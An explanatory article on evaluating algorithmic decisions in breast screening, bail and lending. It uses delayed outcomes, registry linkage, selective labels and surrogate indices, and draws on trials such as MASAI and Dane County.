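# Using delayed outcomes and registry linkage to judge automated decisions

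## Why an automated decision may take years to prove right or wrong

An automated decision is one that an algorithm makes, recommends or sorts, with or without a human check. Screening programmes use algorithms to pick out suspicious mammograms, courts use them to estimate which defendants will miss a hearing, and lenders use them to predict who will repay. The algorithm predicts something that has not happened yet or that nobody can see yet, so nobody can check the prediction on the day of the decision. A reviewer, the person who checks, confirms or overrides the algorithm's output, faces the same difficulty. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unequal Uncertainty* that, for credit and reoffending, the person who decides has no better access to the future than the model has. The evidence arrives later, as a cancer diagnosis, an arrest or a run of missed payments. Researchers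 then have to collect it and work out what it implies about the algorithm and the reviewer.

### A mammogram, a release and a loan

Suppose a woman in her fifties attended breast screening in Sweden in 2021 as part of MASAI, a randomised trial of AI-supported screening. The software scored her mammogram from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes the trial's protocol, under which one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The radiologist, as reviewer, decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. If the radiologist clears her, an interval cancer, which is one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one, would count against that decision. Such cancers are rare; Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity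 comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found fewer than two per 1,000 women, with or without AI. The first women joined the trial in April 2021, and the interval cancer results appeared in January 2026.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reproduce the report that a bail judge in a large mid-Atlantic US city received about one defendant. The algorithm scored the defendant 4 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest and 5 out of 6 for the risk of missing court, and it recommended release on condition that the defendant report in person to pretrial services. The judge could follow that advice, set money bail or order detention, and could consider details the algorithm did not use, such as a full description of the charges. If the judge releases the defendant, a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends counts against the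 decision. Either could happen within a week, but the release counts as a success only when the case closes without either.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that lends to small businesses. According to the accompanying slides, an AI model recommends whether to approve each loan, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer then decides, and may approve an applicant whom the model would reject. An approval counts as a mistake if the borrower defaults, meaning that they fail to repay under a stated rule, such as being more than 90 days past due. Under that rule, no loan can default in its first three months, and a borrower can still default on the last instalment.

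Researchers usually look for these events in a registry, a standing record of events in a population, such as cancers, convictions or credit defaults. They first match each decision to the right person's entry (record linkage), then count the events that fall within a follow-up window, a fixed time after the decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-year window for a trial of a pretrial risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin. Feedback delay, the time between a decision and the evidence of whether it was right, can be shorter or longer than the window. An event may be recorded early, but researchers can't confirm that no event occurred until the window closes, and some people drop out of observation before then (censoring).

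### Four possible results

Call it lenient to clear a woman, release a defendant or approve a loan, and strict to recall, detain or refuse. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, cross the decision with the outcome that would follow if the decision were lenient, whether or not anyone actually made that decision. Carried over to the three examples, their table looks like this:

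| | Lenient decision | Strict decision |
|---|---|---|
| **No bad event would follow leniency** | Right: a healthy woman goes home, a defendant returns to court, a borrower repays | Wrong harshness: a recall without cancer, the detention of someone who would have returned, the refusal of someone who would have repaid |
| **A bad event would follow leniency** | Wrong leniency: a cleared woman has cancer, a released person is rearrested, an approved loan goes unpaid | Right: the recall finds a cancer, detention prevents an offence, refusal avoids a loss |

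Two of the four cells are errors, and one may matter more than the other. Ben-Michael and colleagues combine them into a weighted total, R = p₁₀ + ℓp₀₁, where p₁₀ is the share of all cases that end in wrong leniency, p₀₁ is the share that end in wrong harshness, and ℓ is the weight given to a wrongly harsh decision relative to a wrongly lenient one. When ℓ = 1, R is the share of decisions that are wrong. A court that cares less about needless detention than about new crimes would set ℓ below 1. p₀₁ is hard to measure because doing so requires knowing what people would have done under a decision they never received.

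### Selective labels

Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when they can see outcomes only for people who received one of the possible decisions. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the idea in machine learning to work by Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017, and notes that medicine had long studied a closely related problem, verification bias, in which only selected patients get the definitive test. Registries reveal when a decision was too lenient, because the cancer, arrest or default leaves a record, but they seldom reveal when one was too harsh, because a detained person cannot reoffend outside custody and a refused loan cannot default.

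Bail records can't show whether a detained defendant would have appeared in court if released. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) examined 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania. About 3.8% of all defendants failed to appear in court. Among those denied bail, only 0.01% failed to appear, typically because they had escaped or died. That rate is low because jailers bring prisoners to court, so it isn't evidence that detaining them was the right decision. The study then trained prediction models using five ways of treating the detained defendants' unknown outcomes. One assumed that all of them would have appeared if released, and another that none would have. The choice of treatment affected the predictions more than the choice of model did, and the records offer no way to check which treatment is right.

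The same gap can make it hard to tell whether reviewers do better or worse than an algorithm. When Angelova and colleagues estimated how many judges did worse than the algorithm, their estimates ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on whether they made best-case or worst-case assumptions about the detained defendants. They narrowed this range by using the fact that cases reached judges more or less at random. Lenient judges release some of the people whom strict judges would detain, so the conduct of those released helps to estimate what the others would have done. They estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

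Ben-Michael and colleagues found another way to compare wrongly harsh decisions in Dane County, where the judge was shown the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, the risk score being tested, in a random selection of cases. The cases with and without the recommendation should therefore contain the same proportion of people who would behave well if released. If showing the recommendation lowers the share of correctly lenient decisions by three percentage points, it must raise the share of wrongly harsh ones by the same amount. This gives the difference in wrongly harsh decisions between the two groups, but not the rate in either. Showing the recommendation did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions, and the recommendations alone tended to do worse than the judge, mostly because of unnecessary cash bail.

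This result need not contradict the mid-Atlantic one, because the two studies measured different things in different courts. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and compared how well judges and the algorithm ranked defendants. The Dane County evaluation also took into account how strict the algorithm's recommendations were.

A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Liu and colleagues cite research in which testing a credit algorithm on approved applicants gave misleading results about its accuracy and fairness for everyone who applied.

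In breast screening, a needless recall comes to light quickly because further imaging, and sometimes a biopsy, follows. In PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women, examinations that found no cancer were typically complete within two weeks, according to Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Overdiagnosis, the detection of a cancer that would never have caused harm, is harder to identify because treatment removes the chance to find out how the cancer would have developed. With AI support, radiologists in PRAIM found 1.4 cases per 1,000 women of ductal carcinoma in situ, a growth still confined to the milk ducts, compared with 0.8 without it. Some of the extra cases may be early catches and others overdiagnosis, and Eisemann and colleagues expect to need two to three years of follow-up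 to judge the balance.

### A bad outcome and a wrong decision

Even after an event is observed, evaluators must still determine whether the outcome was bad, whether the decision was wrong given the information available at the time, and whether the reviewer or the algorithm caused any error. A single default, arrest or cancer can be a bad outcome even if the decision was not wrong given that information.

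Suppose a lender approves 100 applicants, each with a 95% chance of repaying, and gains 10 on every loan that is repaid and loses 100 on every default. It can expect five defaults and a profit of 450. The five defaults are bad outcomes, but if 95% was the best estimate anyone could have made, none of the approvals was a mistake. Conversely, an officer who approves a loan on the basis of obviously forged accounts has decided badly even if the borrower repays in full. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) makes the general point that the result of a choice depends partly on uncertain events that the person choosing cannot control. Looking at many loans together helps somewhat. If 12 of the 100 borrowers defaulted, the 95% estimate would be suspect, though it would still be unclear which approvals were mistakes.

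A cancer diagnosed after a negative screen does not always mean that the screen was misread. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening images of 119 Swiss women who later had an interval cancer. The radiologists saw no abnormality in 82 cases (68.9%) and classed the other 37 as potentially missed. A registry would list all 119 as cancers after a negative screen, and anyone who treated that total as a count of mistakes would overstate the radiologists' errors about threefold.

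Overrides can be misread in the same way. Liu and colleagues warn against scoring reviewers by whether they switched to an answer that later proved wrong. A reviewer may have had good reason to think the algorithm was less likely to be right in that case, and then been unlucky.

Finding the cause of a bad outcome also requires knowing what the automated tool recommended. When police rearrest a released defendant, the judge may have trusted a risk score that was too low, or may have ignored a recommendation to detain. The final decision and the outcome are the same in both cases, so they can't show which one happened.

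### Storing the algorithm's original output

PRAIM shows the value of storing the software's output. The software tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal. For the most suspicious, it showed an alert only if the radiologist had first judged the examination unsuspicious. Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had wrongly tagged normal. The alerts led to another 204 cancer diagnoses by correcting the radiologists' initial judgment. In a cancer registry, all 224 look the same, as cancers found at screening with a correct final decision, and only the stored tags and alerts show whose error was corrected.

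Radiologists saw an alert only after their first reading, so researchers can reasonably attribute a change of mind to the alert. The normal tag, however, was visible in the worklist beforehand. If a radiologist misses a cancer in a tagged examination, researchers cannot tell from the stored tag whether the radiologist would have missed it anyway or was less careful after seeing the tag. Researchers can also use stored alerts to identify which women to follow. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw. Whether they were right to reject the other 1,156 will depend largely on which of those women turn out to have cancer.

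Rerunning the algorithm years later is a poor replacement for its original output. The PRAIM software went through ten updates during the study, three of which changed the AI models. *Performance across different versions* reports that a newer release of one product gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for an older release. A rerun on newer software would therefore count warnings that the original version never gave.

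In Dane County, the researchers had a recommendation for every case, including those in which the judge did not see it. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases when it was hidden and about 25% when it was visible. An observer with only the visible recommendations would see 75% agreement and might conclude that judges were following them, although about 70% agreement would have occurred anyway. The small difference fits the wider literature. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) finds at most modest effects of such tools on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Similarly, *Second Opinions*, a study of the online lender LendingClub, found that human reviewers' changes to interest rates predicted later default beyond what the AI had predicted. Testing this requires both the AI's prediction and the final rate.

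Keeping records for longer does not solve the problem of selective labels, in which the decision itself determines which outcomes can be observed. If the algorithm recommends release and the judge detains the defendant, the file records the disagreement but not what the defendant would have done if released. The judge may have prevented a crime or jailed someone for no reason. In screening, a biopsy settles the equivalent dispute, but courts and lenders have no such test, so they can only estimate how many algorithmic errors human review prevented.

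### Three positions on the delay

People who evaluate automated decisions deal with the delay in different ways. Some wait until the follow-up period ends and count the real outcomes, such as interval cancers, arrests or defaults. Others use a substitute outcome that can be measured sooner, such as the number of cancers found at screening. A third group re-examines the decision, by having specialists reread the mammogram or a higher court review the ruling, to judge whether it was sound given the information the algorithm and the human reviewer had at the time.

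## Waiting for the real outcome, and the trials that did

Evaluators wait for the real outcome because early signs can mislead. An early sign usually comes from the process being evaluated. Radiologists who look harder at mammograms find more cancers, and judges who start to follow a risk score make different bail decisions. Both changes are visible within months. But a screening programme can find more cancers and still miss as many of the dangerous ones, and different bail decisions may not prevent any crimes.

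In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, for example, the newer release did better than the older one only on cancers that radiologists were already finding at screening. It gave its highest score to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older release.

Waiting for the real outcome is most informative after a randomised trial. If evaluators randomly choose which cases an algorithm affects, the two groups start out alike, and a clear difference between them years later probably comes from the algorithm. Without random assignment, evaluators may have a count of cancers or arrests but nothing fair to compare it with.

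### MASAI

Between 12 April 2021 and 7 December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in the Swedish screening programme to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. After 19 exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the control group 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The software sorted the mammograms and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, so the researchers had to wait for the interval between screens to pass, which is 18 months to two years for most Swedish women.

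The results came in three stages. An interim safety analysis in 2023 covered the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). In a second analysis, of all the women, the rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the ratio as 1.29, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.09 to 1.51, so the data fit a true increase of 9% to 51%. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

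The results on interval cancers came last, in January 2026, four years and nine months after the first woman joined the trial. Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whose cancer was detected by screening, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were cleared by screening, was 98.5% in both groups.

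MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method was not much worse than the old one. A method that saves 44% of the reading can be worth having even if it prevents no interval cancers, provided it doesn't add many. The researchers set the limit in advance at a 20% increase. Given the control group's rate of 1.76 per 1,000, that allows about 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women, or 19 in a group of 53,000. AI-supported reading would pass only if the whole confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' rates lay below 1.20. The upper end was 1.18, so it narrowly passed.

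Passing that test is different from reducing interval cancers, and some coverage confused the two. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* said that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, also reported a 12% reduction, though the same article calls the numbers comparable. The 12% comes from subtracting the ratio of 0.88 from 1, and its confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The p-value was 0.41, so if AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur in about two out of five trials.

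Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. The difference is 11, and two counts of that size typically differ by about 13 through chance alone. The university's phrase "12 per cent fewer" accurately describes what happened to these women, but it is an overstatement when used as a claim about the effect of AI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, favours AI-supported reading but still labels the reduction nonsignificant.

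The AI group also had fewer of the interval cancers that doctors worry about most, with 75 invasive cancers against 89, 38 that were larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced against 48, and 43 of the more aggressive subtypes against 59. Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive. All three differences favour the AI group, but they are not independent, because one tumour can be invasive, large and aggressive. Even the largest difference is only about one and a half times what chance would typically produce.

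### Seventy-six more found, eleven fewer later

The sensitivity figures imply how many cancers radiologists found at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With 82 interval cancers and a sensitivity of 80.5%, the AI group must have had about 338 cancers found at screening, since 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%. The same calculation gives about 262 for the control group. Both figures agree with the published detection rates.

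| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 | 76 more |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | 11 fewer |
| All cancers | about 420 | about 355 | 65 more |

The trial found 76 more cancers with AI and recorded 11 fewer interval cancers. If every extra cancer had been about to cause symptoms before the next screen, there would have been about 76 fewer interval cancers. Some of the gap may be chance. The confidence interval that The ASCO Post gives for the difference in rates corresponds to between about 37 fewer interval cancers and about 15 more, and the 76 is uncertain too. Going by the counts alone, though, about 65 of the extra cancers had no matching reduction in interval cancers and need another explanation.

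One explanation is that AI helped to find some cancers one or more screening rounds earlier. A slow-growing tumour found in 2022 might otherwise have been found at the next screen in 2024, or the one after. It would never have been an interval cancer, but finding it early may still have spared the woman harsher treatment. The other explanation is that some of the 65 were overdiagnosed, so treating those women did them no good.

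The European panel leans towards the first explanation because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Their small size and lack of spread are weaker evidence than they may seem, because both are likely in cancers that would never have progressed as well as in those caught early. The fact that most were invasive counts somewhat against overdiagnosis, which is more often suspected in growths still confined to the milk ducts.

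Longer follow-up could help show whether AI found cancers early or found harmless ones. If it found cancers early, later screens should find fewer cancers in the AI group than in the control group, and the totals should converge. If it found harmless cancers, the AI group's total should stay higher. This comparison works only while the control group is screened without AI. Once its members also have AI-supported screening, the software will help find their harmless cancers too, and the totals will converge under either explanation. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions had already begun introducing AI-supported screening when the final results came out.

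The same doubt affects sensitivity, which rose by a statistically significant 6.7 percentage points (p = 0.031). If AI had prevented no interval cancers, leaving 93 in both groups, and had only added the 76 detections, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%. So about two-thirds of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening, which was known before the wait for interval cancers began, and would remain even if all 76 were overdiagnosed. Overdiagnosis doesn't improve the interval cancer rate, which is a good reason to make that rate the main outcome of a trial.

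### Two bail trials

In MASAI the final outcome was in line with the early sign, though much smaller. The Dane County bail trial is a clearer case of an early change that did not lead to a change in the final outcome. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At a first hearing in the county, a commissioner (whom other papers on the trial call the judge) decides whether an arrested person can leave on a signature or must first deposit cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment went into the file of every even-numbered case, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), and the lawyers on both sides could also see it. The researchers then waited two years to begin receiving the outcome data, and they reported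 in January 2024, about six and a half years after the first case.

The score changed decisions. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of new criminal activity, 45% were released on a signature bond when the commissioner could see the score, compared with 58% when it was hidden. Most of the difference was due to greater use of cash bail of $500 or less, which rose from 19% to 30%. An evaluator with only these data, which were available by early 2020, could have reported that officials were using the tool and becoming more cautious with the people it rated as risky.

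The person was involved in new criminal activity before the case closed in 28% of cases with the score and 27% of cases without it, which was not a significant difference. There were also no significant differences in violent offences, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended or the measures of racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations but are certain of neither. The score may have been poor at telling risky people from safe ones in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave if released on a signature but not if made to post cash bail. If that is right, moving 13 more people in every 100 from a signature to cash bail would prevent less than one offence per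 100 people, an effect the trial could hardly have detected.

In a related trial in four Utah counties, judges moved in the opposite direction. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analyse 9,855 first arrests from the trial. The judges decided without a hearing, using the charges, a sworn statement by the arresting officer and whatever criminal history they chose to look up. Defendants were randomly assigned to have the Public Safety Assessment added to their files or left out, and they stayed in the same group if arrested again. The judges were much harsher than the tool. They required no cash bail from 18.3% of defendants without the score and 23.6% with it.

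The table below gives each combination of decision and recommendation as a share of its group, and the proportion of those defendants whom police arrested or cited for a new offence within two years. "Release" means the judge required no cash bail.

| Judge's decision and tool's recommendation | Share of cases, score hidden | Share of cases, score shown | New offence within two years, score hidden | New offence within two years, score shown |
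|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release; tool recommended release | 13.3% | 18.0% | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| Release; tool did not | 5.0% | 5.6% | 17.4% | 15.9% |
| Cash bail; tool recommended release | 52.7% | 46.1% | 14.0% | 14.8% |
| Cash bail; tool did not | 29.0% | 30.3% | 23.1% | 23.9% |

Weighting each rate by its share of cases gives an overall rate of about 16% with the score hidden and 17% with it shown, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups of about 5,000. The score made commissioners in Wisconsin stricter with high-risk people and judges in Utah more lenient overall, but rearrests didn't clearly change in either place. This fits the suspicion that bail decisions, within the range these officials were willing to consider, have little influence on who is arrested again. It doesn't prove it, because a modest effect could have gone undetected in either trial.

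The Utah rates also show how easy it is to misread a real outcome. Where the tool recommended release, defendants who received cash bail were rearrested more often than those the judge released (14.0% against 9.8% with the score hidden). The judges may have spotted risks that the tool missed. Cash bail may also have done harm, for instance by causing people to lose their jobs. Imai and colleagues therefore sort defendants by what would happen under both decisions. Some would avoid rearrest either way, some would be rearrested either way, some would be rearrested only if released, and some only if made to post bail. Bail prevents a crime only in the third group, and a rearrest record cannot show which group a person belongs to.

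Because the outcomes were so close, whether the Utah tool is worth using depends largely on values. Imai and colleagues varied the weight they gave to the harms of cash bail and of new crime. The more weight they gave to the harm of cash bail itself, the wider the range of conditions under which judges did better with the score than without it. A county that sees little harm in cash bail has much less reason to adopt the tool.

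### Injuries that the agency did not record

Child protection raises a different problem, because the agency that makes the decision also produces most of the evidence about it. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together*, ran a trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect there, a team of about five social workers discusses the report and decides whether to send an investigator, which they do about 30% of the time. An algorithm scored each child from 1 to 20 on how likely they were to be removed to foster care within two years, based mostly on the family's past dealings with the agency. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. The researchers randomised by mother, so that a family reported again stayed in the same group.

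Grimon and Mills could have judged the tool by removals, by new reports about the same child or by what investigators found, but each of those depends on the agency. The agency itself decides on removals, and the algorithm was built to predict them, so counting them might show only whether staff were still behaving as they had in the past. Investigators can record injuries only in homes the agency has chosen to visit. With the tool, they found injuries in about 11% of the children they were sent to see, compared with 6% without it. Grimon and Mills take this as evidence that the teams were choosing the right homes, not that harm had increased.

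New reports come from outside the agency, but teachers and police officers don't report at random, and more people are watching a family that is already in contact with services. New reports fell by 5%, which was not statistically significant. The direction of the change varied with who was reporting. Reports from the police fell by 12.5% and reports from people working in education rose by 7.6%, though neither change was significant.

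Grimon and Mills instead obtained records from hospitals across the state, which treat injured children whether or not a social worker has opened a file on them. Injury admissions fell by 21% in the group whose teams could see the score, from 0.17 per child to 0.13 (p = 0.068). An index that combined injuries with five other kinds of visit linked to maltreatment, such as emergency admissions and exposure to drugs, fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The number of investigations did not change, which suggests that the teams were choosing better rather than intervening more.

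Hospital records are not fully independent of the agency either. An investigator may send a child to a doctor who then finds an old injury, so the analysis leaves out the first 30 days after each report. Parents who fear an investigation might also avoid hospitals, but the overall number of hospital visits did not fall significantly. For 11% of the children in the tool group, the score was temporarily unavailable when the team tried to look it up. Those children fared about the same as the control group, as one would expect if the score caused the improvement.

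The hospital data also show what happened to children the agency did not investigate, which its own files could not. Among these children, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the teams had the score, though the difference was only marginally significant. The agency investigated neither group after that first report, so the difference should reflect which children the teams chose not to investigate. This comparison is about as close as a trial can come to measuring wrong leniency directly.

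The statistical evidence is moderate. Grimon and Mills listed the hospital outcomes in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans before they see results. They did this on 22 September 2022, when they had the codebooks but not yet the linked records, which limited their freedom to pick whichever outcome looked best. However, they had not specified the index in advance, and hospital visits with a confirmed diagnosis of maltreatment were too rare to show an effect.

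Their data also give a reason to wait longer for outcomes. The hospital records stopped in June 2022, three months after the last children entered the trial. Among children who joined in the first year, whom the researchers could follow for longer, the drop in the index was larger, at 0.06 standard deviations. For the last quarter of children to join, there was no visible effect. If the researchers had followed everyone for only three months, they might have concluded that the tool was useless.

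A second child-protection trial relied on the agency's own kind of evidence, later reports of maltreatment. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and later reports fell. Some of the fall could follow from the placements themselves, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that people were reporting. The children may well have been safer too, and hospital records would help to show whether they were.

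The same standard can be applied to the other trials. Interval cancers come to light outside the screening round, whereas the programme itself finds the cancers detected at screening, and radiologists can raise that number by recalling more women. The bail trials counted arrests, which are made by police rather than judges, although a judge who keeps someone in jail also prevents an arrest. Missed court dates are less independent of the court. In Utah, they counted only if the court issued a warrant, so defendants would appear more reliable in a lenient court.

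### What waiting costs

England is waiting for trial results before deciding whether to change how it reads mammograms. On 23 November 2026, researchers announced the start of EDITH, a trial of AI in breast screening led by the universities of Cambridge and Warwick. The trial will include nearly 700,000 women over three years and has a budget of £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Two radiologists now read each mammogram, and the trial tests whether AI can replace one of them. Zhang (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, a Xinhua news agency report, that at least one radiologist will still read every image, and that the National Health Service will change its practice only if the evidence shows that reading with AI is as safe and effective as the current method.

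English women attend screening every three years between the ages of 50 and 71 (*UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection*, New Statesman, Ghana, 2026). If recruitment lasts until late 2029 and the researchers count interval cancers over the full three years between screens, follow-up will end in late 2032. The results will take longer. MASAI's results were published about 14 months after the last woman's two-year follow-up ended, and in Dane County the equivalent delay was about two years. Follow-up made up less than half of the total wait in both trials. Recruitment, data collection and analysis took up the rest, and more sites or faster access to records could save some of that time.

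England should get a much more precise answer from EDITH, which will be more than six times the size of MASAI. If EDITH divides the women equally and interval cancers are about as common as in Sweden, the confidence interval around a ratio of 0.88 would shrink from 0.65–1.18 to roughly 0.78–0.99. That would be just narrow enough to distinguish a real 12% reduction from no reduction.

Whether delaying AI support harms or benefits women depends on how many of the extra cancers it detects are dangerous, which MASAI left open. In Sweden, AI support added 1.4 detections per 1,000 women. About 2.1 million women in the UK attend screening each year, so the same increase there would mean about 2,900 more cancers detected annually. If those are dangerous cancers caught early, each year of waiting leaves about 2,900 women with a later diagnosis, but if many are harmless, waiting spares women unnecessary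 surgery and radiotherapy. Nobody can tell whether waiting does more harm than good until the long-term outcomes are known.

Waiting has other drawbacks that are more certain. Radiologists are in short supply, and in the meantime they will keep reading most mammograms twice. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* that it will not meet the immediate need for more staff. Software also changes. MASAI tested version 1.7 of a product, and researchers have already evaluated version 2.1, so results in the 2030s may apply to a program that no hospital still uses.

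Some researchers publish in stages to reduce these problems. ScreenTrustMRI, another randomised screening trial, uses AI to select women whose mammograms looked clear but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. It offers an additional MRI scan to half of those who agree to take part. The main outcome is advanced breast cancer over 27 months, but the protocol lets the researchers publish the number of cancers that MRI finds before then. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports those first results. Until the researchers have counted the advanced cancers, the MRI detections have to serve as a proxy.

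## Judging earlier by a substitute outcome

A substitute outcome, or surrogate, can be slow to measure. Breast screening is meant to prevent deaths, so interval cancers are a surrogate, even though the MASAI researchers waited years for them. Trials that measure deaths commonly need tens of thousands of people and one to two decades of follow-up, according to *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials* (Rebolj, Brentnall and colleagues, 2025). Few evaluators of AI in screening will wait that long, so in practice they disagree about how early an outcome can be measured and still be trusted.

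### The case for not waiting

The system keeps making decisions while evaluators wait. A lender that grants 1,000 three-year loans a month will have granted another 36,000 by the time the first month's loans reach the end of their term. If the algorithm approves too many people who can't repay, the delay harms those borrowers as well as the lender.

Software can change during a trial, as well as go out of date before the results arrive. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities who run experiments on ranking algorithms and similar systems. According to the paper, an algorithm that learns from new data keeps changing even if no engineer touches it. A long trial of such an algorithm measures the combined effect of a series of systems, most of which no longer exist by the time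 the trial ends.

A less obvious argument for substitute outcomes is that final outcomes are often rare, and detecting a change in rare events takes very large trials. Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026), in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, simulated trials of screening that saved lives entirely by reducing late-stage cancer. The trials detected the fall in late-stage cancer 76% of the time, but the fall in deaths only 37% of the time. An evaluator who counts only deaths may wait a decade and still not get a clear answer.

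### Prentice's condition and the surrogate index

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that once an evaluator knows a person's substitute outcome, also knowing the person's trial group must not improve the prediction of the final outcome. Later versions of this condition also let the evaluator account for the person's characteristics before the decision. If a lender uses late payment early in the loan as a substitute for default, borrowers who paid on time must default equally often with and without human review, and the same must hold for borrowers who paid late.

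This is a much stronger requirement than predicting the final outcome. Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*, give the example of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that received accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid plaque in the brain, although two large trials conflicted on whether it helped patients. The increase in cash bail in Dane County would have misled evaluators in a similar way, because offending did not fall afterwards.

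Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use Prentice's condition to estimate a long-term effect before anyone has observed it. They combine old data, which contain early measurements and final outcomes, with a new experiment, which so far has only early measurements. The method has three steps:

1. In the old data, learn how the early measurements predict the final outcome.
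2. Use that link to predict the final outcome of each person in the new experiment.
3. Compare the average prediction in the two groups.

Let Y be the final outcome, S the early measurements and X the person's characteristics before the decision. The surrogate index is the average final outcome, in the old data, of people with given values of S and X:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

If a lottery decides whose cases get a human review, the estimated effect of review is

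τ = E[μ(S, X) | review] − E[μ(S, X) | no review]

The answer is correct under three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that, among people with the same characteristics, those who get the review don't differ at the outset from those who don't. The lottery ensures this. Surrogacy is Prentice's condition. Comparability means that people with the same early measurements and characteristics have the same prospects in the old data as in the new experiment. Athey and colleagues prove that these assumptions cannot be tested with the two data sets, because neither records both a person's group and the final outcome.

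Suppose an algorithm approves loans, and the lender sends a random half of them to a reviewer who can reduce the amount or move the payment dates but cannot refuse the loan. In the old data, 40% of loans that were 30 days late by month three went on to default, compared with 4% of the others. In the experiment, 7% of unreviewed loans and 5% of reviewed loans are 30 days late by month three. The predicted default rates are:

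- Without review: 0.07 × 40% + 0.93 × 4% = 6.5%
- With review: 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 4% = 5.8%

So after three months the lender can estimate that review prevents about 72 defaults per 10,000 loans. The lender needs about 2,200 loans in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the fall in early lateness at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the fall in defaults directly would take about 17,500 in each group.

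### How the prediction breaks

Now suppose the reviewers leave the loans unchanged but phone borrowers who are about to become 30 days late and persuade some of them to make a payment. Early lateness still falls from 7% to 5%. But the two borrowers in every hundred who made the extra payment can afford the loan no better than before, and 40% of them still default. The true default rate stays at 6.5%, while the index gives 5.8%.

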